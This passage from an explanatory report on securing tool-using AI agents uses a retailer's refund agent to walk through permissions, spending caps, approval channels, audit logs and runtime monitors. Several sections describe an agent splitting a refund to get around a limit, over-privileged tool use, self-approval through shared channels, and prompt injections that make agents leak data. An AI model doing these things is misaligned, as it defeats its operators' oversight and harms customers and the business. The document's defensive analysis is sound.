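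But the combined system withheld a necessary permission in 23% of tasks, compared with 2% for roles alone. The 84.4% figure includes these wrongly removed permissions, and a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable classifier must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and meet a standard for precision. No version met both requirements. An attacker who can influence the task description could also get the model to grant too many permissions.

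The refund agent does the same job every time, so giving it its own narrow role restricts it nearly as much as per-task access would, without having to predict what each task needs. Per-task access makes more sense for a general assistant that drafts a report in the morning and updates a database in the afternoon. If the system withholds access that the assistant needs, the assistant should be able to ask a person for it.

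Operators can also make an agent's access expire. If the refund agent works ten hours a day and its credentials are valid only during those hours, a thief could use them for 70 hours a week instead of 168. Expiry doesn't limit the damage the agent can do while it is working.

### What the refund agent needs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels, which the retailer could apply as follows.

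| Level | Permission for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| Visible tools | Read messages, look up orders, read the tracking page, send refunds |
| Each call | The refund tool works only after the courier's page lists the parcel as lost |
| Arguments | At most $200 in total per parcel, to the card that paid for the order |
| Data returned | One order at a time, without the full card number |
| Delegation | A payments agent that it calls may send this refund and do nothing else |

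The agent can therefore read from three systems, write to one and delete nothing. The retailer should grant these rights separately, because the mistakes they allow have different consequences. An improper read can leak data, staff can often correct an improper write, and a deletion may be permanent. Some systems bundle the rights, as the PocketOS token did.

A refund tool should look up the card number itself instead of taking it from the model, so that nobody can get the model to supply the wrong one.

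### The largest loss in an hour

Suppose the only limit on an agent is $200 per refund. If each copy of the agent can send a refund every ten seconds and there are enough orders to refund, each copy can pay out up to $72,000 an hour. If genuine refunds for lost parcels have never exceeded $1,400 in an hour, the retailer can cap refunds at $2,000 an hour across all copies without delaying normal work.

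| Limits | Largest possible loss in an hour |
| --- | --- |
| $200 per refund, one copy | 360 × $200 = $72,000 |
| $200 per refund, forty copies | 40 × $72,000 = $2,880,000 |
| The same, with a shared cap of $2,000 | $2,000 |

The cap works only if one system counts every refund. AWS's temporal policies can't do this, because they count only within a single session. It would be better to enforce the cap at the payment provider, or in a small service that alone holds the payment key. That service must reserve each amount against the cap before paying it. Otherwise forty copies could check the total at once, each find $200 remaining, and together send $8,000. The cap should also cover a rolling hour, because a total that resets at three o'clock would allow $2,000 just before three and another $2,000 just after.

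At $2,000 an hour, a faulty agent could still pay out $96,000 over a weekend. A daily cap of $8,000 would reduce that to $16,000. But a fault can use up any cap, and customers with genuine claims then have to wait.

### Making mistakes reversible

An agent that tests software should have credentials that work only in the test system. A separate test system gives little protection if the agent can find a key to the live system, as happened at PocketOS. Agents will still make some errors within their limits, so staff also need a way to undo them.

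Backups should also be in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can open, with a setting that prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a fixed date. A nightly backup still leaves up to a day of orders at risk. Staff should practise restoring from the backups, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing until they need it.

A backup can restore the order system, but it can't recover money that has been refunded. The retailer can instead hold every refund for two hours before sending it to the payment provider. An employee who notices a problem can then cancel whatever is still in the queue, which would be up to $4,000 at the hourly cap. Customers would get their money two hours later, and the delay helps only if somebody checks the queue during that time.

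### Permissions borrowed from a person

When an agent acts for a person, its permissions should not exceed that person's. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, a design for controlling which company data and actions agents can reach, writes the rule as:

P(agent) ⊂ P(user)

An agent may do only some of the things that the person using it may do, and nothing else. For any action open to both, the agent must need at least as much approval as the person. The rule prevents an employee who can't see the payroll from getting it by asking an agent.

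The rule gives much less protection when the person has broad access. If the retailer's finance manager has 500 permissions, including paying suppliers and changing bank details, an agent with 499 of them satisfies the rule. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one common type of token for GitHub, where developers store code, gives an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all the code repositories open to its user. The agent would have this access even if its task were only to correct a spelling mistake in one repository.

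The retailer should therefore also compare the agent's permissions with the task:

P(agent) ⊆ P(user) ∩ P(task)

The symbol ∩ stands for what the two sets have in common. The refund agent would get only the few of the manager's 500 permissions that refunds require.

Unnecessary access is risky partly because agents use it. The same paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. An operator could try telling agents to prefer the weakest adequate tool and to retry it before choosing a stronger one, as *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) did. But *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling agents to follow least privilege helps only a little once failures accumulate. It also found that displaying each tool's privilege level reduced the problem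 in every model where it was measurable. Removing the unnecessary tool is more reliable than either instructing agents or displaying privilege levels.

Permission checks also depend on correctly labelled documents. In Mouzouni's first evaluation, a sales agent received human resources or finance documents in 38 of 47 queries, although every permission check passed. The program that fetched documents had no folder limit and labelled everything it found as sales material. Testing the permission engine alone could not have revealed this fault.

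### When the agent reads other people's text

The refund agent has to read text from outsiders, including customers' messages and the courier's page. A language model receives this text in the same input as its instructions and can mistake one for the other. A customer with no access to the payment system may therefore be able to write a message that makes the agent use its own access on the customer's behalf. The permission checks all pass, because the agent is allowed to send refunds. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the idea to agents' tools.

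One remedy is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In a design called CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a summary. The program uses these values without showing them to the planning model. An instruction planted in the untrusted text can change a value or affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.

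*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when one agent calls another. The researchers asked a group of CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. A line planted in the applicant database then made the notification agent email the data to an outside address. To prevent this, the researchers send instructions and data in separate fields and block any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the separate fields. On another set of tasks, full protection reduced the completion rate by about 25 percentage points on average, and by about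 14 for the two strongest models.

A newer defence has much smaller drawbacks. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) observe in *SPILLWAY* that tools usually return a sender's address or an account number in a dedicated field, whereas planted instructions arrive in free text. Before the agent sends a message or payment, fixed rules check that the destination came from the user's request or from one of these fields. Other rules remove text that looks like instructions before the agent's model reads it. A second model can reconsider some refusals, but never when the destination appeared in the removed text.

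Lim and colleagues tested this on three small models with four sets of tasks. Attack success fell from 30.5% to zero, while the share of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%. The zero is less impressive because one of the removal rules targets the benchmark's own attack template. But in a separate test on one model, the destination check blocked every attack without the removal rules. Attacks from a model trained to defeat such defences succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% against an unprotected agent.

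A destination check doesn't establish whether an action is appropriate. If an agent follows the line "refund this customer twice" in a courier's email, both refunds pass the check because they go to the right person. The retailer needs its per-parcel limit to stop the second one.

Checks on where a value came from can also block legitimate tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so the paper's defence blocked the payment, just as it would have if an attacker had put their own account number there. With one small model, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%.

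This type of defence has done less well in other tests. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two such defences to agents that run typed commands and found no clear security gain from either. One of them also cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models. CaMeL completed no tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests, but Peters-Gill and colleagues got it to work after describing the format of each tool's output in advance. Results seem to depend heavily on how well the defence is fitted to the tools, so an operator should measure both attack success and completed tasks on its own system.

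### Approval as a permission

A person could have checked the electricity payment by comparing the account number with last month's. The retailer can likewise have employees review refunds that are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, such as $520 for a lost camera. The agent can propose such a refund, but the payment system sends it only after an employee approves.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read without approval and requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages. Fixed rules should classify each request, because planted text could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as routine. Sending every small refund to a person would lead to approval fatigue, in which reviewers stop reading what they approve.

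The reviewer needs to see what the action will do. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval screen that reads "Update customer record" when the action directly changes a live database. AWS recommends showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences along with the proposed action. For the camera, the screen should show the order number, the parcel's value, earlier refunds for the order and the courier's status. These facts should come directly from the order system and the courier, since the agent's summary might leave out an important one.

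An approval should apply only to the order and amount in the request, and only once. If nobody answers, the system should reject the request. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an attacker could otherwise submit a request on a Friday and have it approved automatically before anyone returns on Monday.

The reviewer's answer also has to reach the payment system by a route the agent can't use. If approval is just the word "yes" in the agent's conversation, the agent could write it, or a planted message could contain it. If the agent can read a one-time code meant for the reviewer, it can enter the code itself. Mouzouni therefore sets three conditions for high-risk approvals: the channel is outside the agent's environment, the agent can neither read it nor write to it, and the reviewer authenticates separately.

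In April 2026, Mouzouni checked the public documentation of four large agent platforms against these conditions. No platform enforced all three, and none required separate authentication for the approval.

| Platform | How a person approves | Why the channel is not separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Replies to an email | The reply returns as data that the agent's later steps can read |
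| Salesforce Agentforce | Takes over through an escalation | The escalation happens in the agent's own conversation |
| AWS Bedrock | Confirms in the application that calls the agent | The answer returns in the agent's session |
| Google Vertex AI | Confirms a tool call | The confirmation stays in the agent's session, and the confirmed call enters the model's next input |

AWS has since added tools that let customers build a separate channel, including the rule language Dogwood, which InfoQ covered in August. AWS's example rule allows a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Under that rule, one approval would also cover a second identical sale in that hour, so the retailer would need another rule to prevent duplicate refunds.

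By June, AWS had also connected its agent platform to Step Functions, a service for running workflows, which lets customers require human approval around an agent's run. In one pattern AWS describes, the workflow pauses until a reviewer answers in a separate application, which holds the credentials needed to resume the workflow. A customer who keeps the agent out of that application and requires a second login factor there would meet all three conditions. But AWS doesn't require this, and its simpler built-in confirmation still goes through the calling application.

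Mouzouni's November revision leaves the ratings of all four platforms unchanged, but the ratings are based on documentation from the first quarter of 2026. A company that uses Microsoft, Salesforce or Google should check the current product before relying on these ratings. One way to check is to tell an agent in a test system to approve its own request and see whether the action goes through.

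## Keeping records that can settle what happened

A separate approval channel stops the refund agent from approving its own requests. But if somebody asks a month later whether an employee approved a particular refund, the answer depends on what the retailer recorded.

Suppose the retailer now requires an employee's approval for any refund above $200, and the courier loses a $340 lens. The customer gets the refund, but when the finance manager later notices the payment, nobody remembers approving it. The agent's log has one line: "10:09, refund sent, order 5518, $340, success".

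### Five things an auditor has to establish

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set out five requirements that records must meet before anyone can give a defensible verdict on an agent's action.

| Requirement | Question about the lens | What the one-line log offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Order, amount, time and result, but not the card that received the money |
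| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Nothing about earlier attempts, blocks or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | No answer, because the rule depends on an approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Neither the person who asked nor the person who approved |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | No protection against later editing |

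A log can list every action but omit details needed to reconstruct what happened, so the researchers measure action recoverability in two ways. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary details that the log records about those actions. If reconstructing a refund takes five details (order, amount, time, result and card), a log that lists every refund but always omits the card has 100% coverage and 80% fidelity.

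Records need to include context because the same action can follow very different events. If a gate had blocked the $340 refund and the agent had then sent $200 and $140, a log of successful payments would show two ordinary refunds. A reviewer would need the record of the blocked attempt to see that the agent had worked around the rule.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that if every log entry relevant to a rule lacks a field needed to check the rule, the log can't show whether the agent complied, no matter how many other events it contains.

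To check a refund against the retailer's rule, the finance manager needs to know its amount, when it was made, and whether that amount had already been approved for that order. The log has no approval field, so the manager can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many refunds are logged this way.

The gap also affects every other rule about approvals, such as one that makes approvals expire after an hour or one that bars employees from approving refunds to themselves. If three of the retailer's five refund rules involve approvals, it can use its log to check whether the agent followed only the other two, or 40% of the rules.

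The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, and the researchers say it is "not a deep result". It is also slightly too strong for this case, since a checker could clear a $150 refund without looking for an approval. But the checker still can't decide the large refunds, which the rule exists to control. It is better to write the rules before choosing the fields, because nobody can add a field to entries already recorded.

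A missing approval proves a violation only if the approval log is complete for the relevant period. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm that lost an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving data to new storage. An approval from that hour may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. General claims are harder to prove than to disprove. One unapproved refund refutes the claim that "an employee approves every refund above $200", but supporting the claim takes evidence about every such refund.

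### What to write down

A log with the entries below would have settled the question about the lens.

| Time | Event | Main details | Written by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02:10 | Refund requested | Call 71, order 5518, $340, card on file | Gate |
| 10:02:10 | Request held | Rule on refunds above $200, version 4; no approval found | Gate |
| 10:09:42 | Approval granted | Employee's ID, order 5518, $340, valid once | Approval service |
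| 10:09:43 | Refund allowed | Call 71, with the approval's ID | Gate |
| 10:09:44 | First payment attempt | Call 71, no answer from the provider | Refund service |
| 10:09:54 | Second payment attempt | Call 71, paid, with the provider's payment number | Refund service |

The held request has its own entry, which records the version of the rule in force at the time. The approval service logs the approval, because an entry written by the agent would prove only that the agent reported one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also lists the data accessed and its classification among the fields that compliance guidance requires, and stresses creating each record when the event happens, not at the end of the workflow.

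Both payment attempts have the same call number, so an investigator can see that they were for one refund. A payment provider that receives this number can also recognise the retry and avoid paying twice. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a gate that uses the same technique for its own log. When a client repeats a request that the gate has already recorded, the gate returns the stored answer and does not add a second log entry.

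Records of handoffs between agents need more fields. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording both agents' identities, the parent task, the permissions and the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the rights requested and the rights granted. In its example, a department's agent asks that another agent be given a refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000. The permission check grants neither, because the department's agent has no payment right to pass on. This mismatch between the rights requested and granted should trigger an alert, since a request for a right that nobody in the chain held may come from a planted instruction.

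The retailer must also decide what happens when the log fails. Shaw tested a gate that saves each decision to disk before answering and refuses to answer if it can't. In 70 runs, nearly all with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk, the gate handled 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached a client was missing from the log. With a common faster setting, which confirms a save before the data reach the disk, database crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received.

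Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. On the test laptop, one customer's log could take a median of 58.5 decisions a second, which is plenty for the retailer, whose forty copies of the agent can send at most four refunds a second in total. During a logging failure, the retailer could let the agent continue with harmless actions, such as reading the tracking page, and save a marker showing that an entry is missing.

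A log entry showing that the gate allowed a refund doesn't prove that the refund happened. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's deadline and 287 recorded requests got no answer. So the log for the lens needs the provider's payment number as well as the gate's permission.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash chain lets a checker detect edits to old entries. Each entry stores a hash calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

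hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, ‖ joins the two pieces of data, and H is the hash function, usually one called SHA-256. A much weaker function is easier to follow by hand: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund amount and keep the last three digits. With an agreed starting number of 163, the three camera refunds from earlier produce this chain:

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
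| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $200 | 163 × 7 + 200 = 1,341 | 341 |
| 2 | $200 | 341 × 7 + 200 = 2,587 | 587 |
| 3 | $120 | 587 × 7 + 120 = 4,229 | 229 |

Now somebody changes the second refund to $20 to hide the overpayment. A checker calculates 341 × 7 + 20 = 2,407, which gives 407 instead of the stored 587. If the forger replaces 587 with 407, the third entry no longer matches, because 407 × 7 + 120 = 2,969, which gives 969 instead of 229. The forger can then replace 229 with 969, and the whole chain will verify. The checker can detect the forgery only if somebody else kept a copy of the original final hash, 229.

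Deleting the third entry is even easier, since the remaining two still verify. The toy function also makes it easy to find two entries with the same hash, because a second refund of $1,200 would also give 587. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### Who holds the keys

A digital signature adds a private key to this scheme. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one, so a forger without it can't validly sign altered entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash-chained entries and signed entries.

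The ranking leaves out who controls the signing key, which matters just as much. If the agent can use the key, it can sign false entries. A separate signing service prevents that, but the retailer's administrators could still rewrite the log and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a log kept within the operator's systems still requires trusting the operator.

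The retailer can reduce that need by regularly sending the latest hash to an auditor, or to storage that nobody can overwrite, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests for the head of its chain. If it does this every hour, a dishonest administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without contradicting the outside copy. Signing an old log protects it only from later changes, and somebody may already have altered it.

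### What a signature cannot show

No signature can prove that a log is complete. Zhao shows this with two possible histories. In one, an agent performs two approved actions and records both. In the other, it also performs an unapproved action but doesn't record it. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes and signatures. Any check that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't reliably confirm that every action was approved.

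Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a real harness, the program that runs an agent's loop and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to the harness and then made it falsify 28 records as it wrote them, omitting the model's reply from 14 and adding an invented sentence to the other 14. The chain still verified every time. An unmodified harness, SWE-agent, also left gaps in its records. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, it rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs.

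Careful reading is a poor substitute for a complete record. When researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. A majority vote of human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

Adding a second record, written independently of the first, works much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model, then checked the ledger and the harness's record against each other. This check, using rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records in runs with a model from another company.

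The payment provider keeps its own record of refunds, which the retailer can compare with its log. If the provider lists 412 refunds for the day and the retailer's log lists 411, somebody should look for the missing one. A refund that appears only in the retailer's log also needs an explanation. The comparison works less well for actions that no outside system records, such as a promise to a customer on the retailer's own chat page.

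### What agent software records today

Nian and colleagues argue that most agent software is unready for audits, citing 617 security findings from a scan of six prominent open-source projects. Of these, 269 were rated critical, and 64% of the 617 involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. But the findings are signs of possible security weaknesses, and a project with many of them could still keep excellent logs. Static scans also produce false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version scanned OpenClaw, a separate project, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probably false.

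The paper is also limited because all its evidence comes from tools its researchers built, including a gate that writes signed records with little delay. The researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used a language model to judge each framework from its source code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 and judged that the other partly met this standard.

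The closest thing to a common log format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a run into spans, each covering one operation, and links every span to the one that started it. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports that the conventions now cover agents, workflows and the Model Context Protocol but still have the status "Development". They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

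Field names can therefore still change. The database company Greptime (2026) lists a version that replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies that existing tools on older versions should not switch by default. Two products can therefore follow the conventions but use different names, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other. The retailer should store the version number with each record.

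A standard span may also lack information an auditor needs. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a span for a call doesn't necessarily identify the policy decision or the delegated authority, and that different delegations can leave identical traces. The retailer would have to add its own fields for approvals and rule versions. Tracing software often saves only a sample of traces, which is enough to find slow requests but may omit a disputed refund, so the retailer should also check that its software keeps the trace of every refund.

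### Privacy, secrecy and storage

The most useful records are often the most sensitive. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that diagnosing a bad response usually requires the actual prompt and output, which standard conventions exclude by default. The refund agent's full trajectory includes customers' names, addresses and complaints, along with the retailer's instructions and perhaps its fraud rules, so a thief who could read the logs might not need to break into the order system.

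Storage is the easier problem for a firm of this size. If the agent handles 5,000 conversations a day and each trajectory takes 200 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 365 gigabytes, which is cheap to keep. Storage costs more for firms whose agents read large documents or work all day on code.

Storing only hashes, as in Gupta's receipts, doesn't reliably hide the original values. There are only 20,000 possible refund amounts from one cent to $200, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Mixing a long random secret into each value before hashing prevents this. Auditors need the amounts and order numbers anyway, so the retailer should keep those readable to authorised staff and protect the conversations more strongly.

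*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the content of each event and allows events to be disclosed one at a time. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the content instead of the encrypted content, so an operator can erase old content and the chain still verifies. The log still proves that a decision took place but no longer contains the customer's message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that an operator who deletes whole entries must either keep proofs of their place in the chain or accept a date before which nobody can check the log.

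The retailer could keep the short entries for years and the conversations for 90 days. If a customer disputes a refund after four months, an auditor could check the amount and the approval but not what the customer told the agent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit. The answer probably depends on the rules the auditor has to check, which is another reason to write those rules first.

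### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes only an agent's final text survives, for example after somebody pastes it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to work out which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of tokens as it writes. An auditor with all the keys looks for these shifts in the text.

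With four to six agents, the method, which uses hidden signals, attributed 81.8–86.7% of tokens to the correct agent. The best method that used only the wording attributed 72.9–76.6% correctly. A separate test on different conversations measured accuracy in identifying which agent had caused a failure, which is harder than identifying who wrote what. With the agents' names left in, accuracy was 33–54%. After the researchers removed the names, it was 21.5–24.5% with the hidden signals and 0–4.2% without them.

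These results are useful for finding a lead but too weak for assigning blame. The method also works only if the agents used the keys while writing, which a firm that rents a model usually can't arrange, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. In the lens case, the method might show which agent wrote "your refund is approved", but not whether an employee had approved the refund. To find that out, the retailer would have to search its email and the approval service's records.

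### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the retailer should keep whatever the model's provider makes available of it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's saved state is generally not enough to reconstruct this reasoning faithfully, so an operator has to record it at the time.

An investigator can check an agent's stated reasoning. If the refund agent wrote "the courier has confirmed the loss" while the tracking page showed "delayed", it misread or ignored the page. If it wrote "I will split this to stay under the limit", the retailer would have good reason to suspect a deliberate workaround and could search for the same phrase in other conversations.

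But this text, like the confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents, comes from the model whose behaviour is in question, and it can leave out something that influenced the choice. Dai and colleagues therefore classify an agent's own words as narration rather than corroboration. When AI models read the records, they labelled 18 to 55 percentage points more of their evidence as corroborated than the researchers' rules supported.

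The retailer can get better evidence of a cause by changing one thing and running the case again. In a test system, it could repeat the camera refund 50 times with the original instruction and 50 times with "at most $200 in total for each parcel". If the agent splits the refund in 40 runs with the original wording and in one with the new wording, the wording very probably caused the split, whatever reasons the agent gave. This works only if the retailer recorded the exact instructions, model version and tool results, and the supplier still offers that version.

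## Checking actions while the agent runs

Repeating a case in a test system can reveal why the refund agent split a payment, but by then the customer already has the money. To prevent an improper refund, the retailer needs a check that runs while the agent works. A rule-based gate checks each request against fixed rules before the tool runs. A statistical baseline compares the agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour. A model-based monitor is a language model that reads the trajectory and judges whether the actions fit the task.

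Suppose the courier is three days late with a $90 lamp. This courier reports in sentences instead of status codes, and its tracking page reads "delayed at the depot, new date to follow". The refund agent treats the lamp as lost and refunds the customer in full. The refund is improper because the retailer's specification allows refunds for lost parcels but not for late ones.

| Check | Information it uses | Time it needs | The lamp refund |
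| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based gate | The request, plus any earlier steps or totals in the rules | Milliseconds | Passes: permitted tool, right order of steps, under $200 |
| Statistical baseline | Counts and sequences from many past actions | Hours to weeks | Passes: the same four tool calls as any other refund |
| Model-based monitor | The text of the trajectory | Seconds to minutes | May be caught, if the monitor receives the courier's page |

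The gate can confirm that the agent opened the tracking page, but only the model-based monitor could interpret the sentence on it.

### What the tests of gates show

Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a gate that some of them built (other security systems share the name). When an agent attempts to call a tool, Aegis extracts all the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gate that Shaw tested has the same three options.

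Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they took effect. It also stopped six of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

The 48 blocked attacks are weak evidence that the gate would catch errors nobody has foreseen. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48. They were chosen from known categories, and developers usually write rules with the same categories in mind. All 48 were also attacks, whereas the lamp refund contains no planted command or suspicious address. It resembles the 500 harmless calls, so a test like this would count letting it through as a success. Nian and colleagues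 claim that such a gate is practical and fast, but not that it makes agents safe.

Making a gate stricter can block more attacks but also more legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate that combines fixed rules with a model for unclear cases and sends some decisions to a person. With its default settings, the gate blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks that got through on the default settings were ambiguous actions that the model had classified as harmless in context. Testing also showed that the fixed rules did not cover some files containing credentials.

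A gate that examines tool calls can miss what a tool does once it runs. In an example from *AgentBouncer* (2026), a coding agent calls a tool meant to validate a code change, but the tool contains an attack. AgentBouncer therefore checks the requests that tools make to the operating system, such as opening a file. In its tests, defences that read only the trajectory could not stop hidden attacks without refusing most tool calls. The fixed rules of AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, missed attacks and blocked legitimate work.

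AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. Most tools recovered, so the tool failed in only 7.45% of those cases, or about one in 400 harmless calls overall. A wrong denial does more harm at the retailer, because if the gate wrongly refuses a refund, the customer doesn't get the money until somebody intervenes. The retailer also couldn't use this method on a tool that runs on its supplier's computers.

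### When past behaviour is a useful guide

A baseline can detect the lamp problem only after the agent has repeated it many times. Suppose the refund agent normally sends 150 refunds a day. If refunds occur independently, the daily total typically varies by about 12, the square root of 150. An agent that starts refunding 40 late parcels a day raises the total to 190, more than three times the usual variation, so the retailer could get an alert that evening. If it refunds only ten a day, the retailer needs 16 days, and 160 improper refunds, to get equally strong evidence. Real totals also vary with the weather and the season, so the wait would probably be longer.

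Baselines can also compare patterns of actions. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a design for supervising agents developed at the bank Barclays, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is the share of actions of type *i* in the baseline, qᵢ is their share in recent behaviour, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In an ordinary conversation, the refund agent might use each of its four tools once, so each accounts for a quarter of the calls. In the camera conversation, three of the six calls were refunds, which gives a divergence of about 0.05. But a conversation in which the agent reads three messages, issues one refund and uses the other two tools once each gets the same score, because the formula treats all tools alike. The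 retailer would learn more from a measure chosen for this purpose, such as refunds per parcel, which is normally one and was three for the camera.

Baselines suit the refund agent because it does the same job thousands of times, so a departure from the usual pattern is rare and worth investigating. A general assistant might draft a report one morning and reorganise a database the next, so its operator would have to tolerate constant alarms or set the threshold so high that few problems would trigger one.

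Even a repetitive agent becomes difficult to monitor this way when its model changes. If a new model looks up every order twice, all its conversations will depart from the baseline, though none of them is improper. A new model could also start confusing late parcels with lost ones while making the same calls as before, and comparing its calls with the baseline would miss the error. The retailer should build a new baseline by running the new model on old messages in a test system, and should have people check a sample of those runs. Otherwise, any mistakes in the runs become part of the baseline.

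A new agent has no past behaviour to compare with. MI9 uses a baseline from agents with similar goals where it can, and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds and adjusts them as data accumulate. It also keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals and accepts a new goal only if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it. This helps when an agent's task changes, but not when the model changes and the goal stays the same, which MI9 is meant to flag as drift.

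### How MI9 combines the methods

MI9 adds rules about sequences of actions, permissions that can change during a run, and a graded set of responses. It first sets how closely each agent is supervised by scoring its autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers between sessions) out of 12 each. If the refund agent scored 5, 2 and 3, its index would be (5/12 + 2/12 + 3/12) / 3, or about 0.28, in the second-lowest of four tiers. The index measures capability rather than potential damage, so an agent that only answers questions about deliveries could score the same as one that sends refunds. Business impact is factored in separately, when selecting a response.

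Each sequence rule becomes a finite-state machine, a small program that is in one of a few states and moves between them when certain events happen. In one example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer; otherwise it reports a violation. The machine starts when the agent calls the transfer tool, so on its own it would report a missing approval a minute after the money had gone. To prevent the loss, the operator also needs a gate that holds the transfer until the machine accepts it.

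In the researchers' tests, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% for OpenTelemetry combined with a general policy engine. But it blocked only 57.8% of attempts while they were happening, which is the more relevant number for an operator that wants to prevent harm. The published false positive rate of 0.0121% is the number of false alarms divided by all detections, so it doesn't show how often MI9 would interrupt legitimate work.

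These tests ran MI9 on synthetic logs rather than real agents. One language model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family generated the 1,033 scenarios, another wrote the agents' logs, and a model from the same family judged the results. The logs included the events about goals and reasoning that MI9 monitors, and the rival systems weren't set up to use them. Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that many real agents don't expose these events, and they call for tests in live systems.

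### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

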